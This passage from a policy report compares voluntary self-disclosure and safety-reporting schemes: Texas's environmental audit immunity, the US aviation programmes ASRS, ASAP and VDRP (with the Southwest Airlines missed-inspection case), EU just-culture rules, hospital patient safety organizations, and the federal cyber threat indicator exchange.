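The provisions for new owners probably offer the best chance of bringing serious violations to light. Since the 2013 amendment, a buyer can audit a facility before the purchase and has 45 days after closing to disclose what it found. The buyer must certify that it was not responsible for compliance at the site and was not under common control with the seller. To continue auditing, it files a notice and has up to six months after closing to finish.

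Boyer calls this a "clean slate", since the buyer avoids penalties for the previous owner's violations. The buyer also has good reason to look for expensive problems before closing, because it can still negotiate the price or withdraw. De La Cruz recommended that the seller conduct its own audit at the same time, in case the sale falls through. TCEQ's totals don't separate buyers' disclosures from the rest, so it's impossible to tell from them whether buyers report worse violations than others do.

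#### Accidents after a notice

A plant that filed a notice, disclosed nothing and later had a serious accident would deserve attention, because its audit may have missed the cause or its managers may have known about it. One such case would prove little, because so many sites file notices. But notices name each site, and Texas requires facilities to report emissions incidents. TCEQ received 2,088 of these reports in fiscal year 2024. Researchers could therefore systematically compare the later incidents of sites that disclosed violations, sites that filed only a notice, and similar sites that filed nothing. They would need to account for plant size, because large plants probably have more incidents and conduct more audits.

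### The dispute over secrecy and lost penalties

The EPA opposed the Act from the start. Texas wanted authority to run several federal environmental programmes itself, and the EPA cited the Act as part of the reason for its reluctance to grant it. The two sides negotiated, and in 1997 the legislature made the changes they had agreed:

- It removed the audit privilege in criminal cases and the immunity from criminal penalties.
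- It expressly preserved the legal protections for whistleblowers.
- It excluded violations that create an imminent and substantial risk of injury, even if nobody has been hurt.
- It excluded violations that bring the firm a substantial competitive advantage.
- It allowed state agencies to review information in an audit report if another law requires that information to be available.

TCEQ says these changes "did not significantly affect" how it had been applying the Act. If so, either the agency was already cautious or the changes concerned rare cases. In 2017 the legislature moved the Act into the state's Health and Safety Code.

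The 1997 changes left most of the civil privilege in place. TCEQ does not routinely see audit reports, and its policy is to return any report submitted as confidential unless a confidentiality agreement already exists. The agency usually knows only what the firm writes in its disclosure, which may be a brief description of the violation, some dates and a plan for correcting it. If a report describes five corroded tanks and the disclosure mentions one, TCEQ has no easy way to discover the other four. Sharing the report with the EPA would waive the privilege, so a firm that fears a lawsuit has a reason to withhold it from the EPA too.

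The other complaint is that the state loses penalties. TCEQ resolves most violations without a penalty. In fiscal year 2024, it issued 15,235 notices of violation, which are warning letters, and 1,083 administrative orders, or about one order for every 14 letters. If that year's 1,828 disclosures had otherwise led to orders at the same rate, the state would have given up just over $1 million. If every disclosure had led to an average order, it would have given up about $16 million. The loss could be less than $1 million, since TCEQ would not have found every violation, or more if the disclosures included serious violations.

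The Act's defenders say it exposes problems that the state would otherwise miss. TCEQ argues that ordinary inspections would not have found many of the disclosed violations, because finding them takes expensive sampling or a long review of data. The guide gives no figures, but the low number of inspections makes this plausible. TCEQ regulates more than 834,000 facilities and individuals, and made about 63,000 on-site investigations in fiscal year 2025. Programmes that check water rights made about 38,000 of these, leaving about 25,000, or three for every hundred regulated entities. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that total on-site investigations fell by 3,600 from the year before.

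Fewer inspections make self-audits more valuable to the state but give firms less reason to report what they find. Some of these firms might have audited themselves even without the Act.

TCEQ also cites its high compliance rates as a sign that the self-audit programme and its other efforts are working. In fiscal year 2025, 97% of the air facilities it inspected were in compliance. That rate counts only violations serious enough for formal enforcement. In the previous year, regional inspectors found at least one violation in 17% of their investigations, according to Mills-Jurach's figures. The rate for air facilities was also 97% in fiscal year 2019 and never fell below 94% in between, so it is little help in judging what the self-audits added.

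The EPA has since moved closer to the Texas approach. Craig Pritzlaff, who wrote its "compliance first" memorandum of December 2025, previously ran the TCEQ office that receives the notices and disclosures.

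## Aviation: protected reports from airlines and their staff

The EPA and Texas offer immunity to firms, and only for violations. Aviation regulators also take reports from individual employees, who can describe a hazard even if nobody has broken a rule. The three main US aviation schemes differ in who reports, who receives the report and which penalties the reporter escapes.

### Reports from individuals to NASA

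On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

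The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by paying NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. The FAA chose NASA because NASA does not investigate or punish pilots. Anyone can send in a report. NASA's analysts remove details that could identify the reporter, alert the responsible authority if they see a hazard, and publish a selection of the reports in a database.

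People who file reports get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report against them unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it will still waive the fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days and the FAA has not found them in violation in the past five years. A pilot who may have strayed from an assigned altitude therefore has good reason to file a report as a precaution, and NASA encourages this with the slogan "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" A Texas notice of audit is a similarly easy precaution, but a report to NASA has to describe something that happened.

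NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots but only 260 from mechanics. It issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 250 reports. Reports that didn't lead to an alert can still be useful, since many may describe the same hazard, and researchers use them too. NASA says that ASRS contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks during critical phases of flight. It also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

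Railways, hospitals and fire services have set up similar systems. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) looks to aviation reporting for lessons on governing AI.

### Reports from staff to their airline

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to their own airline. The airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement, and each appoints a member of an *event review committee*. The committee decides whether to accept a report and recommends corrections. If it accepts the report, the employee is protected from legal and disciplinary action, but may have to retrain or may receive a warning letter.

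*FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009), an audit of the FAA by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, counted 73 participating airlines. They had 172 agreements with different groups of staff, including 66 with pilots, the most of any group.

The auditors could not find out how many accidents airlines had accepted into the programme, because confidentiality rules barred them from seeing the airlines' records and the FAA had no national data. Some smaller programmes publish their own figures. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* lists 2,079 reports about 1,458 events for the charter operators in its programme. Few of these reports seem to involve broken rules. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows 210 reports and six regulatory violations in January 2025, falling to 146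 reports and no violations by June. The foundation suggests that members may have been flying more safely, but also that fewer people may have been reporting.

The 2009 audit began with a death in El Paso, Texas, in January 2006. Two pilots ran an engine at the gate while a contract mechanic looked for an oil leak, and the engine sucked the mechanic in. The pilots filed an ASAP report within 24 hours, and the committee accepted it. The FAA's representative on the committee had flown for the same airline. An FAA inspector complained that the pilots had been reckless, but the rules excluded only "intentional disregard for safety", and committee members had trouble interpreting the phrase. The auditors objected to accepting reports of any accident, which ASRS already excluded, because the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigate accidents anyway.

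Some committees treated the programme as an amnesty and considered any corrective action unfair. Many pilots regarded an extra flight test as punishment. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways withdrew from the programme over how their airlines had treated people who reported, and Delta's pilots stayed out for two years. These withdrawals suggest that even mild consequences can stop people from reporting. But if the committee can't order retraining, a report may reveal a problem that no one corrects.

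The auditors also found airlines reporting the same problems every quarter, such as flying at the wrong altitude, and proposing the same improvements. They took this as a sign of an ineffective programme. They may be right, but crews will always make some altitude errors, and the number of reports can't show whether the errors became rarer.

### Disclosures by the airlines themselves

The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP) is the aviation scheme closest to the EPA's Audit Policy. A company reports its own violation, and the FAA closes the case with a letter instead of a civil penalty. The FAA's notice *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to Support Corporate Safety Management* (2026) specifies that ASAP covers only the individuals in a company, and the company itself still has to use the VDRP.

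The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed To Improve FAA's Oversight of the Voluntary Disclosure* (2014) lists the conditions:

1. The airline tells the FAA immediately after detecting the violation, and before the FAA learns of it by other means.
2. The violation was inadvertent.
3. The violation does not cast doubt on whether the airline is qualified to operate.
4. The airline acted immediately to stop the conduct that caused the violation.
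5. The airline has developed, or is developing, a "comprehensive fix" with a timetable and a self-audit to check that it worked.
6. An approved manager submitted the disclosure.

Since 2008, 98% of the carriers operating under the FAA's rules for scheduled and larger charter airlines had participated. The auditors sampled ten carriers, which together made 1,335 disclosures from October 2007 to July 2012, or about 28 a year each. The average airline probably disclosed less, because the sample favoured carriers with many disclosures.

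| | ASRS | ASAP | VDRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Any individual | Employees of a participating company | The company |
| Who receives the report | NASA | The employer, then a committee that includes the FAA | The FAA |
| What the reporter avoids | Use of the report in enforcement; a fine or suspension for most inadvertent violations | Legal and disciplinary action | A civil penalty |
| Number of reports | Over 10,000 a month | 2,079 in one charter programme in 2025 | 1,335 from ten airlines in just under five years |

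The violations that airlines disclosed were more often substantive than those in the EPA's files. Most of the 1,335 disclosures concerned maintenance. The three largest categories were documentation errors, inspections not done on time, and mistakes in the maintenance itself. No category had more than 209 cases, so documentation errors made up at most 16% of the total, whereas over nine-tenths of the violations in the EPA's files were failures to report or notify. The categories aren't strictly comparable, and a missing signature on a maintenance record may mean that nobody did the work. But the difference is large enough to show that firms will disclose more than paperwork violations under the right conditions.

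One likely reason is that an airline expects someone else to reveal the violation. Employees' ASAP reports are among the main ways that airlines discover violations, and an FAA inspector sits on the committee that reads them. At seven of the ten airlines, managers said their FAA office strongly encouraged them to file a company disclosure for incidents that staff had reported. The FAA can accept such a disclosure even after learning of the violation through ASAP, so the airline can still get immunity when an employee reports first. An airline also has more to lose from an unrepaired fault than a factory has from emissions that drift over its neighbours, because a crash could ruin the airline.

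### Southwest Airlines and the missed inspections

In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later issued an *airworthiness directive*, a binding safety order, requiring airlines to inspect older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights. An airline that finds it has missed an inspection must ground the aircraft immediately.

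Southwest Airlines flew 46 aircraft without these inspections for up to nine months. The aircraft made about 60,000 flights and carried an estimated 6 million passengers, according to the inspector general's testimony to Congress, *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (Scovel, 2008).

Southwest discovered the problem on 14 March 2007 and told the FAA the next day that it might affect 100 aircraft. The FAA's principal inspector for Southwest's maintenance encouraged the airline to use the VDRP instead of ordering it to ground the aircraft. On 19 March Southwest formally disclosed that 47 aircraft had missed the inspection, a figure it later corrected to 46, and said it was now in compliance. But it kept flying uninspected aircraft until 23 March, with the inspector's verbal permission. Between 14 and 23 March, the aircraft made 1,451 flights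 with about 145,000 passengers. When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in five.

On 22 March, another FAA inspector saw a mechanic at Chicago's Midway Airport repairing a crack on an aircraft he believed Southwest had reported. A colleague told him that the principal inspector had let those aircraft keep flying. He and a second FAA inspector became whistleblowers.

The FAA was slow to act on what its staff told it. A review in April 2007 found that Southwest had knowingly operated unairworthy aircraft and that the principal inspector had condoned it, but the agency only moved him to another office. He later admitted that he should have grounded the aircraft, and said he had thought that doing so "would have negative consequences for the FAA". The agency did not start enforcement action or obtain the aircraft's registration numbers until November. Meanwhile, one of the whistleblowers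 spent five months off his oversight duties because of an anonymous complaint that nobody substantiated.

The principal inspector's office had been close to the airline for years. In 2005 the inspector's manager objected that he had let Southwest disclose a violation that an FAA inspector had already found, which the rules forbid. In 2006 an inspector who reported to him left the FAA and two weeks later became the Southwest manager responsible for compliance with safety directives and for voluntary disclosures. The FAA had not examined Southwest's system for following safety directives since 1999.

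In March 2008 the FAA proposed fining Southwest Airlines $10.2 million, the largest fine ever against an airline. Southwest said it would appeal, calling the inspections "routine and redundant" and the matter "never a safety of flight issue", as Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Hits Southwest Airlines with Record $10.2 Million Proposed Fine* (2008) reported. It eventually settled for $7.5 million, which would double if it failed to make the agreed improvements, according to AviationPros' *FAA Settles Southwest Airlines Civil Penalty for $7.5 Million*. FlightGlobal counted 13 improvements, some of which went beyond the FAA's rules. The settlement came to about $125 per flight.

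### Which condition failed

Southwest did not meet the fourth condition, because it kept flying the uninspected aircraft. That alone should have disqualified it from immunity. It is also doubtful that the airline met the second condition. The missed inspections may have been inadvertent until 14 March, but it made the next 1,451 flights knowing about them.

Grounding the aircraft would have been the expensive part of disclosing. The 46 were about a third of the Southwest aircraft covered by the directive and made around 160 flights a day. The inspector let them keep flying and still gave the airline immunity. That removed most of the cost of disclosing and so made it more attractive, but it gave up the prompt repair that the FAA was offering immunity to get. Southwest could have avoided some of the cost of grounding anyway. Scovel found that several of the aircraft landed repeatedly at airports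 where mechanics could have inspected them.

Southwest's fix also failed to last, as the fifth condition requires. The airline said it had counselled the staff responsible for safety directives and would add one employee, and the FAA accepted this. From December 2006 to March 2008, Southwest reported eight violations of four directives, with five of the violations reported in 2008. The FAA accepted five of the eight into the VDRP. The last violation was discovered only because Scovel's office asked the airline to check its figures, and it involved an aircraft that had missed the same fuselage inspection as the original 46.

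Still, Southwest told the FAA about a serious violation that the FAA's inspectors had missed, which is what a disclosure scheme is for. If the principal inspector had grounded the aircraft on 15 March, the case would have been a good example of the programme working.

### What the FAA changed and what auditors found later

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008) made eight recommendations. They included having a second official review each disclosure, checking that corrections worked, and barring former inspectors from acting as an airline's liaison with the FAA for a period such as two years. The FAA agreed to carry out six in full. It refused to rotate supervisory inspectors between airlines, and only partly accepted an independent office to investigate safety concerns raised by its own employees. Congress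 created such an office in 2012.

By the time of the 2014 audit, senior managers had to approve both the acceptance and the closure of each disclosure. The managers often had little to go on, however. The auditors examined 110 disclosures and found that:

- 77 had no details of any follow-up inspection;
- 42 did not contain enough information to show that the airline had properly made the correction and that it was working;
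- at seven of the ten FAA offices, inspectors did not routinely review the airlines' self-audits;
- three of the ten airlines had not done the required self-audits at all.

Some of the missing inspections may have taken place. Inspectors said they recorded them in other databases, but the auditors couldn't match those entries to particular disclosures. In other cases the correction clearly hadn't happened. One airline had missed a mandatory inspection of an aircraft battery and promised to upgrade its tracking software. The upgrade ran into problems, and the airline missed another inspection. Even after the airline disclosed the second miss, the FAA's inspectors didn't know that the first correction was incomplete.

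Repeat disclosures were still hard to spot. Inspectors at eight of the ten offices relied on memory, although many offices had high staff turnover. A new inspector at one major airline accepted three disclosures about flights with too few flight attendants before realising that the FAA had already accepted nine similar ones. Over five years, another airline disclosed 31 violations of the rules on flying with broken equipment, and mostly responded by correcting the individuals involved.

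The programme could also work well. One airline disclosed that it had installed an expired battery on an aircraft, traced the mistake to its parts-tracking system and corrected the system. It had reported no similar incident since. The auditors wanted every airline to record the cause of each violation, so that inspectors could tell whether two disclosures had the same cause.

### Close calls near Washington

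On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an airliner landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The NTSB, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, then looked for earlier warnings. It found that from October 2021 to December 2024, helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

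Most of these encounters were probably legal, because controllers near the airport routinely relied on pilots to see and avoid each other. The 85 closest, about two a month, are harder to dismiss. The NTSB also found that at least once a month from 2011 to 2024, an airliner's collision-avoidance system instructed its pilots to climb or descend because of a helicopter.

Tracking equipment records each aircraft's position whether or not the pilot notices anything, so the counts of distances don't depend on anyone's willingness to report, and immunity doesn't affect how many close calls the data contain. Voluntary reports can add what the equipment misses, such as a confusing chart or a misheard instruction, but their number depends on people's willingness to file them. The monthly figure drew on both kinds of information. The GAO noted in 2010 that fear of sanctions and the cost of equipment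 had kept some airlines, especially smaller ones, out of the FAA's voluntary programmes, which include collecting data from equipment on aircraft.

The FAA had the data before the collision near Washington but failed to act on it. The helicopter route left as little as 75 feet of vertical separation between helicopters and planes approaching one of the runways. In January 2026 the NTSB listed the route's placement among the causes of the collision, along with the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on earlier recommendations.

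Auditors had warned about this weakness for years. In 2009 the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA did not analyse ASAP reports nationally for trends, and that the system it was building to combine safety databases could not yet identify new risks. In 2014 the office found that the FAA was not using VDRP disclosures to find national risks either. Better immunity would have done little to help the FAA, because it was already failing to use the reports it received.

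### The European rules

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and certain other staff to report listed types of occurrence that may pose a significant risk to safety. They have 72 hours to do so, normally by telling their employer, which then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. Anyone can voluntarily report other occurrences and hazards. Missed crack inspections like Southwest's would probably have to be reported.

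The Regulation also requires an organisation that identifies an actual or potential safety risk to send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days of the report and, in principle, its final results within three months. These deadlines address the problem the American auditors kept finding, although an airline can meet them with a poor analysis.

Staff who report get protection from both the state and their employer. National authorities may not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations that they know of only from a report, although national criminal law still applies. Employers may not penalise staff who report, or colleagues mentioned in a report, because of what it contains. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional care. Each organisation must adopt internal rules on how it applies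 these principles, and each country must name a body to which staff can complain if their employer breaks them.

The Regulation calls this approach *just culture*, and its definition covers "front-line operators or other persons" who make honest mistakes. The Regulation has no equivalent of the VDRP, in which a company earns a waiver by proposing a fix.

### Protecting an employee and immunising a firm

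Employees often know about a hazard but can't fix it. A mechanic who sees that the airline is skipping inspections can't ground the fleet and may be fired for complaining. The regulator gives up little by protecting the mechanic, because it can still fine the airline. In the El Paso case, the pilots received warning letters, while FAA investigators recommended a $55,000 penalty against their airline.

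Dana's worry about forgiveness applies to firms, because they decide how much to spend on maintenance and keep the money they save by delaying it. Pilots have less opportunity to exploit their immunity this way, since they gain little from a careless approach and would be on board if it went wrong.

Immunity also encourages a firm to disclose by removing the penalty if it comes forward. Protection for its staff adds to that incentive, because it makes the regulator more likely to find out about a violation the firm hides. If employees feel safe reporting, they could make detection likely enough that a serious violation is worth disclosing, even if the regulator carries out no extra inspections.

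For this to work, the regulator has to learn which firm is involved. ASAP allows that because an FAA inspector sits on the committee. ASRS mostly doesn't, because NASA removes the identities of the airline and the reporter before publishing anything. ASRS is therefore better for warning other pilots about a dangerous approach than for discovering that one airline has stopped inspecting its aircraft.

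None of the three schemes protected the people who exposed the Southwest case. They worked for the FAA and had to report their own supervisor.

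## Legal protection for sharing medical errors and cyber threats

Pilots can report hazards to NASA without having broken any rule, and two US laws give organisations a similar way to share safety information. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects hospitals that share information about medical errors, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. Neither law waives a penalty, because neither depends on anyone admitting a violation. Both schemes attracted members, but a handful of them supply most of the information in the national systems.

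### How hospitals report errors in confidence

Congress passed the 2005 Act after the Institute of Medicine called for a national system to learn from medical errors in *To Err Is Human*. Hospitals feared that anything they told others about an error would be used against them in court. The Act therefore created *patient safety organisations* (PSOs), outside bodies that collect and analyse information about errors, and made what hospitals send them privileged.

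Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug. The hospital interviews the staff, writes an analysis of what went wrong and sends it to its PSO. If the patient sues, the Act's protection works like an audit privilege. The patient's lawyers can get the medical record, which the Act doesn't protect, but generally not the analysis.

A patient safety organization (PSO) can be a consulting firm, a healthcare provider or another body, but not a health insurer or a regulator. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), keeps the official list of PSOs. To stay listed, a PSO needs contracts with at least two providers and must certify every three years that it still qualifies. PSOs receive no federal money for this work.

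PSOs can forward reports to a national database, the Network of Patient Safety Databases, which also takes reports of near misses and unsafe conditions. A contractor first removes anything that identifies the hospital, so AHRQ and the rest of HHS never learn which hospital was involved. The database accepts reports only in the *Common Formats*, standard definitions and forms that AHRQ designed.

### How many hospitals joined and how many reports reached the database

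In 2018 the HHS inspector general's office, the department's internal watchdog, surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals, and 79% replied. *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) reports that 59% worked with a PSO, which would be about 2,000 of the 3,400 general hospitals nationwide. That is a high rate for a voluntary scheme. Of the participating hospitals, 83% said the legal protection had been very important in their decision to join.

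Far less reached the national database. By 2019 only 18 PSOs had ever sent it anything, and three of them had supplied 87% of the records. Of the 74 PSOs that answered the survey, 31 couldn't contribute because they neither used the Common Formats nor converted their data into them.

The number of contributors has not grown since. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) reports that between 3 and 13 PSOs sent data each year from 2010 to 2022. In AHRQ's 2023 survey, 44 PSOs said they worked with hospitals, and 23 used some version of the Common Formats. Only three of the 44 had sent data in 2022.

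The database received 200,110 reports in 2022, while one PSO told the inspector general that it alone collects 500,000 a year. The database had grown from 740,000 records in 2017 to 1.8 million in 2019, or by about 530,000 a year. If records added and reports received are comparable, the number of reports per year had fallen by more than half by 2022.

Many errors never reach a PSO either, because the hospital doesn't record them, and legal protection can't bring unrecorded errors to light. The HHS inspector general found that a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm from their care in October 2018. Its follow-up study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals' own reporting systems had missed about half of these events. One reason, according to TechTarget's account of the study, was that hospitals define harm differently, so an event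 that staff must report at one hospital may not count at another.

### The cybersecurity law and its automated exchange

The 2015 Act covers *cyber threat indicators*, which are technical clues to an attack, such as the internet address it came from or the sender of a fraudulent email. It also covers defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks the address. A bank that spots an attack can share these with the government or other banks, and the Act gives it liability and antitrust protection for doing so, as American Banker notes in *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns*. Customers whose records were stolen in the attack can still sue the bank over the theft.

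The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has the same initials as the Act, opened an automated exchange for indicators, called Automated Indicator Sharing, in March 2016. Suppose a power company finds malicious software communicating with a particular server. Its system sends the server's address to CISA in a standard format. CISA removes personal information unrelated to the threat, hides the company's name and sends the address to the other participants, whose security software can then block it. Participation is free, and participants can receive indicators without sending any.

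#### Whether the law is still in force

The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026, before Congress extended it to 30 September 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December. It was still in force, with 18 days left, when Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) appeared on 23 November.

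The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Industry groups say that another lapse would also endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse in which companies and agencies work together to find and patch software vulnerabilities.

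### Participants and indicators since 2016

The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the inspector general of CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | – |
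| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

The total number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The number of indicators rose and fell much more sharply, mainly because of two participants. In 2022 a federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped sharing. The inspector general attributed this to "unspecified security concerns", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

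A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024. It supplied 89% of that year's indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so CISA was probably counting the same ones twice. Without this platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, compared with 1.1 million the year before.

The number of participants who contributed is harder to establish. DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) attributes the poor quality of the information partly to the small number of participants who shared indicators. For the latest review, CISA officials named four federal bodies that had contributed: the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy, the Defense Department's cybercrime centre, and US Customs and Border Protection.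 At the time, 18 federal agencies and three parts of DHS had direct connections for receiving indicators.

Even an accurate count of contributors wouldn't show whether the indicators were useful. One well-explained warning might do more to protect an entire industry than the thousands of addresses that a single attack can produce and the attacker abandons within days. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the inspector general's review of 2019 and 2020, a period of record volume, which found that the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". CISA has since added a score to each indicator so that participants can filter out the doubtful ones.

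### Why members contribute so little

In both schemes, as with the Texas notices of audit, more participants join than report. A Texas firm might report nothing because it found nothing wrong, but that is much less plausible for a PSO that holds thousands of error reports, so there must be other reasons.

#### No duty to contribute

AHRQ can't require a PSO to send anything to the national database, and companies don't have to share their cyber threat indicators. Requiring them to share would presumably bring in more information, but the experience of federal agencies suggests that the requirement would need enforcement. In January 2016 a White House memorandum told agencies to participate actively in the exchange and to set aside resources for it. The number of federal participants reached 52 in 2020 and fell to 21 a year later.

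Joining a PSO is just as voluntary as contributing to the database, so the lack of a duty also can't explain why so many hospitals joined one.

#### Little in return

Because there is no penalty to avoid here, the condition for disclosure in the first section needs a different benefit on one side. An organisation that considers only its own interest will contribute when

*B* > *c* + *K*,

where *B* is the benefit it gets only by contributing, *c* is the cost of preparing the information and *K* is the expected collateral cost, such as a lawsuit or a leak.

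*B* can be large for a hospital reporting to a PSO. Reporting gives the PSO the data it needs to analyse the hospital's own errors and compare its record with those of similar hospitals. Of the hospitals that receive such comparisons, 96% find them helpful.

For a PSO deciding whether to forward the reports, *B* is close to zero. Experts told the inspector general that the national analysis mostly shows broad trends, such as how often each type of event occurs, which does little to help a hospital prevent the next one. In the 2018 survey, 42 of 74 PSOs said it was unclear how contributing would benefit them. *c* is high, because many PSOs would have to translate their records into the Common Formats, and the translated records may be of little use. At one PSO, as many as 80% of events ended up in the category "other".

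The same reasoning applies to companies in the cyber exchange. They can receive indicators without sending any, so they lose little by not contributing, even if the exchange works well. Preparing indicators for outsiders takes staff time, and CISA officials said some federal bodies were reluctant to spend it or thought they had nothing original to offer.

This explanation fits the evidence best because participation is high where members get something back for their own data and low where they don't.

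#### Doubts about the protection

Hospitals have some reason to doubt that the privilege will protect their reports. An Illinois appeals court upheld it in 2012 for a pharmacy's incident reports, but the supreme courts of Kentucky and Florida later ruled that it doesn't cover reports hospitals create to comply with state law. HHS said in 2016 guidance that information prepared for any purpose other than reporting to a PSO is not protected. A hospital that writes one analysis for both the state and its PSO may therefore lose the privilege. One PSO said some Florida hospitals had stopped reporting because of this uncertainty.

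Nearly three-quarters of the hospitals that hadn't joined a patient safety organization (PSO) cited doubts about the legal protection as a factor. But 97% said that a PSO would duplicate other safety work, and 87% mentioned the workload. Among members, 27% found the legal uncertainty a challenge. So the doubts keep some hospitals out and probably make others report less, but they are not the main obstacle to joining.

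Hospitals' fears may matter more for the database. Some hospitals fear that HHS would see their reports and punish them, perhaps by cutting their Medicare payments. Removing identifying details should prevent this, but a hospital that doesn't trust the process can ask its PSO not to forward its data. Hospitals also worry that hackers could steal the reports.

Doubts about the law explain much less in cybersecurity. The exchange lost 71% of its participants between 2020 and 2023, although the Act's protection was in force throughout. Participation also fell among federal agencies, which have much less to fear from lawsuits than companies do.

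The lapses of 2025 and 2026 offer a better test. CISA officials had expected companies to share less if the Act expired. If monthly figures show that companies shared about as much during the lapses as before, the protection is less important than industry groups claim. But the lapses were short, and the first coincided with a government shutdown, which may itself have disrupted the exchange. Companies may also have expected Congress to renew the law.

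#### Information that stays at a lower level

Much of the missing information exists below the national level. The PSO with 500,000 reports a year can study them even if it forwards none. CISA officials likewise said that some federal bodies preferred to share only with other agencies, and that others had policies that allowed them to share only within their own sector. The exchange offers no separate channel for doing so.

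Some of this information may also be better shared within a local group. Participants complained more about the difficulty of finding indicators relevant to their sector than about the number of indicators. A hospital, for example, doesn't need every warning about attacks on power stations. But a PSO with 47 member hospitals, the median in 2023, may see a rare equipment fault only once, whereas a national database would reveal a pattern.

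### What the national counts miss

In the 2018 survey, 97% of hospitals that worked with a PSO found the relationship valuable, 80% said the PSO's feedback had helped prevent further errors, and 63% believed it had measurably improved safety. One hospital said its PSO had warned members about a malfunctioning medical device, which the hospital then found on its premises and dealt with. The national database would not have recorded this episode.

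These are the members' own opinions, and hospitals that had found their PSO useless would probably have left. HHS OIG found little research on whether the programme as a whole improves safety. Nationally, the share of hospitalised Medicare patients who were harmed barely changed, from 27% in 2008 to 25% in 2018, but this doesn't show that PSOs failed. About two-thirds of member hospitals had joined within the five years before the survey, leaving little time for any effect to appear, and the rate might have risen without PSOs.

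The privilege also has a downside for patients. A patient advocacy group told the inspector general that hospitals may be sending reports to PSOs just to keep them from injured patients and their families. The inspector general didn't establish whether this happens. If it does, a rise in reports to PSOs could be partly due to hospitals trying to conceal them.

Part of the case for the cybersecurity law is that, according to GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*, organisations outside the federal government previously had no readily available way to share threat information. GAO also reports that the Act led to the automated tools. A joint review by the inspectors general of several agencies, summarised on Mondaq, judged sharing under the Act adequate, though it too found barriers.

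The number of participants also understates the exchange's reach. The platform that joined in 2024 passes on data from its own customers, so one participant may represent many companies. Some participants can redistribute what they receive. The Act also protects companies that share directly with each other, and CISA's figures don't cover that sharing.

It is still unclear how much good the exchange does. The private participants that spoke to the inspector general called it useful and effective, but only 10 of the 135 participants approached gave any feedback, and none of those 10 was a federal agency. The exchange costs an average of $1 million a month to run. In 2024, CISA gave up one form of sharing, that of classified indicators, after concluding that its successes didn't justify the spending on technology and staff.

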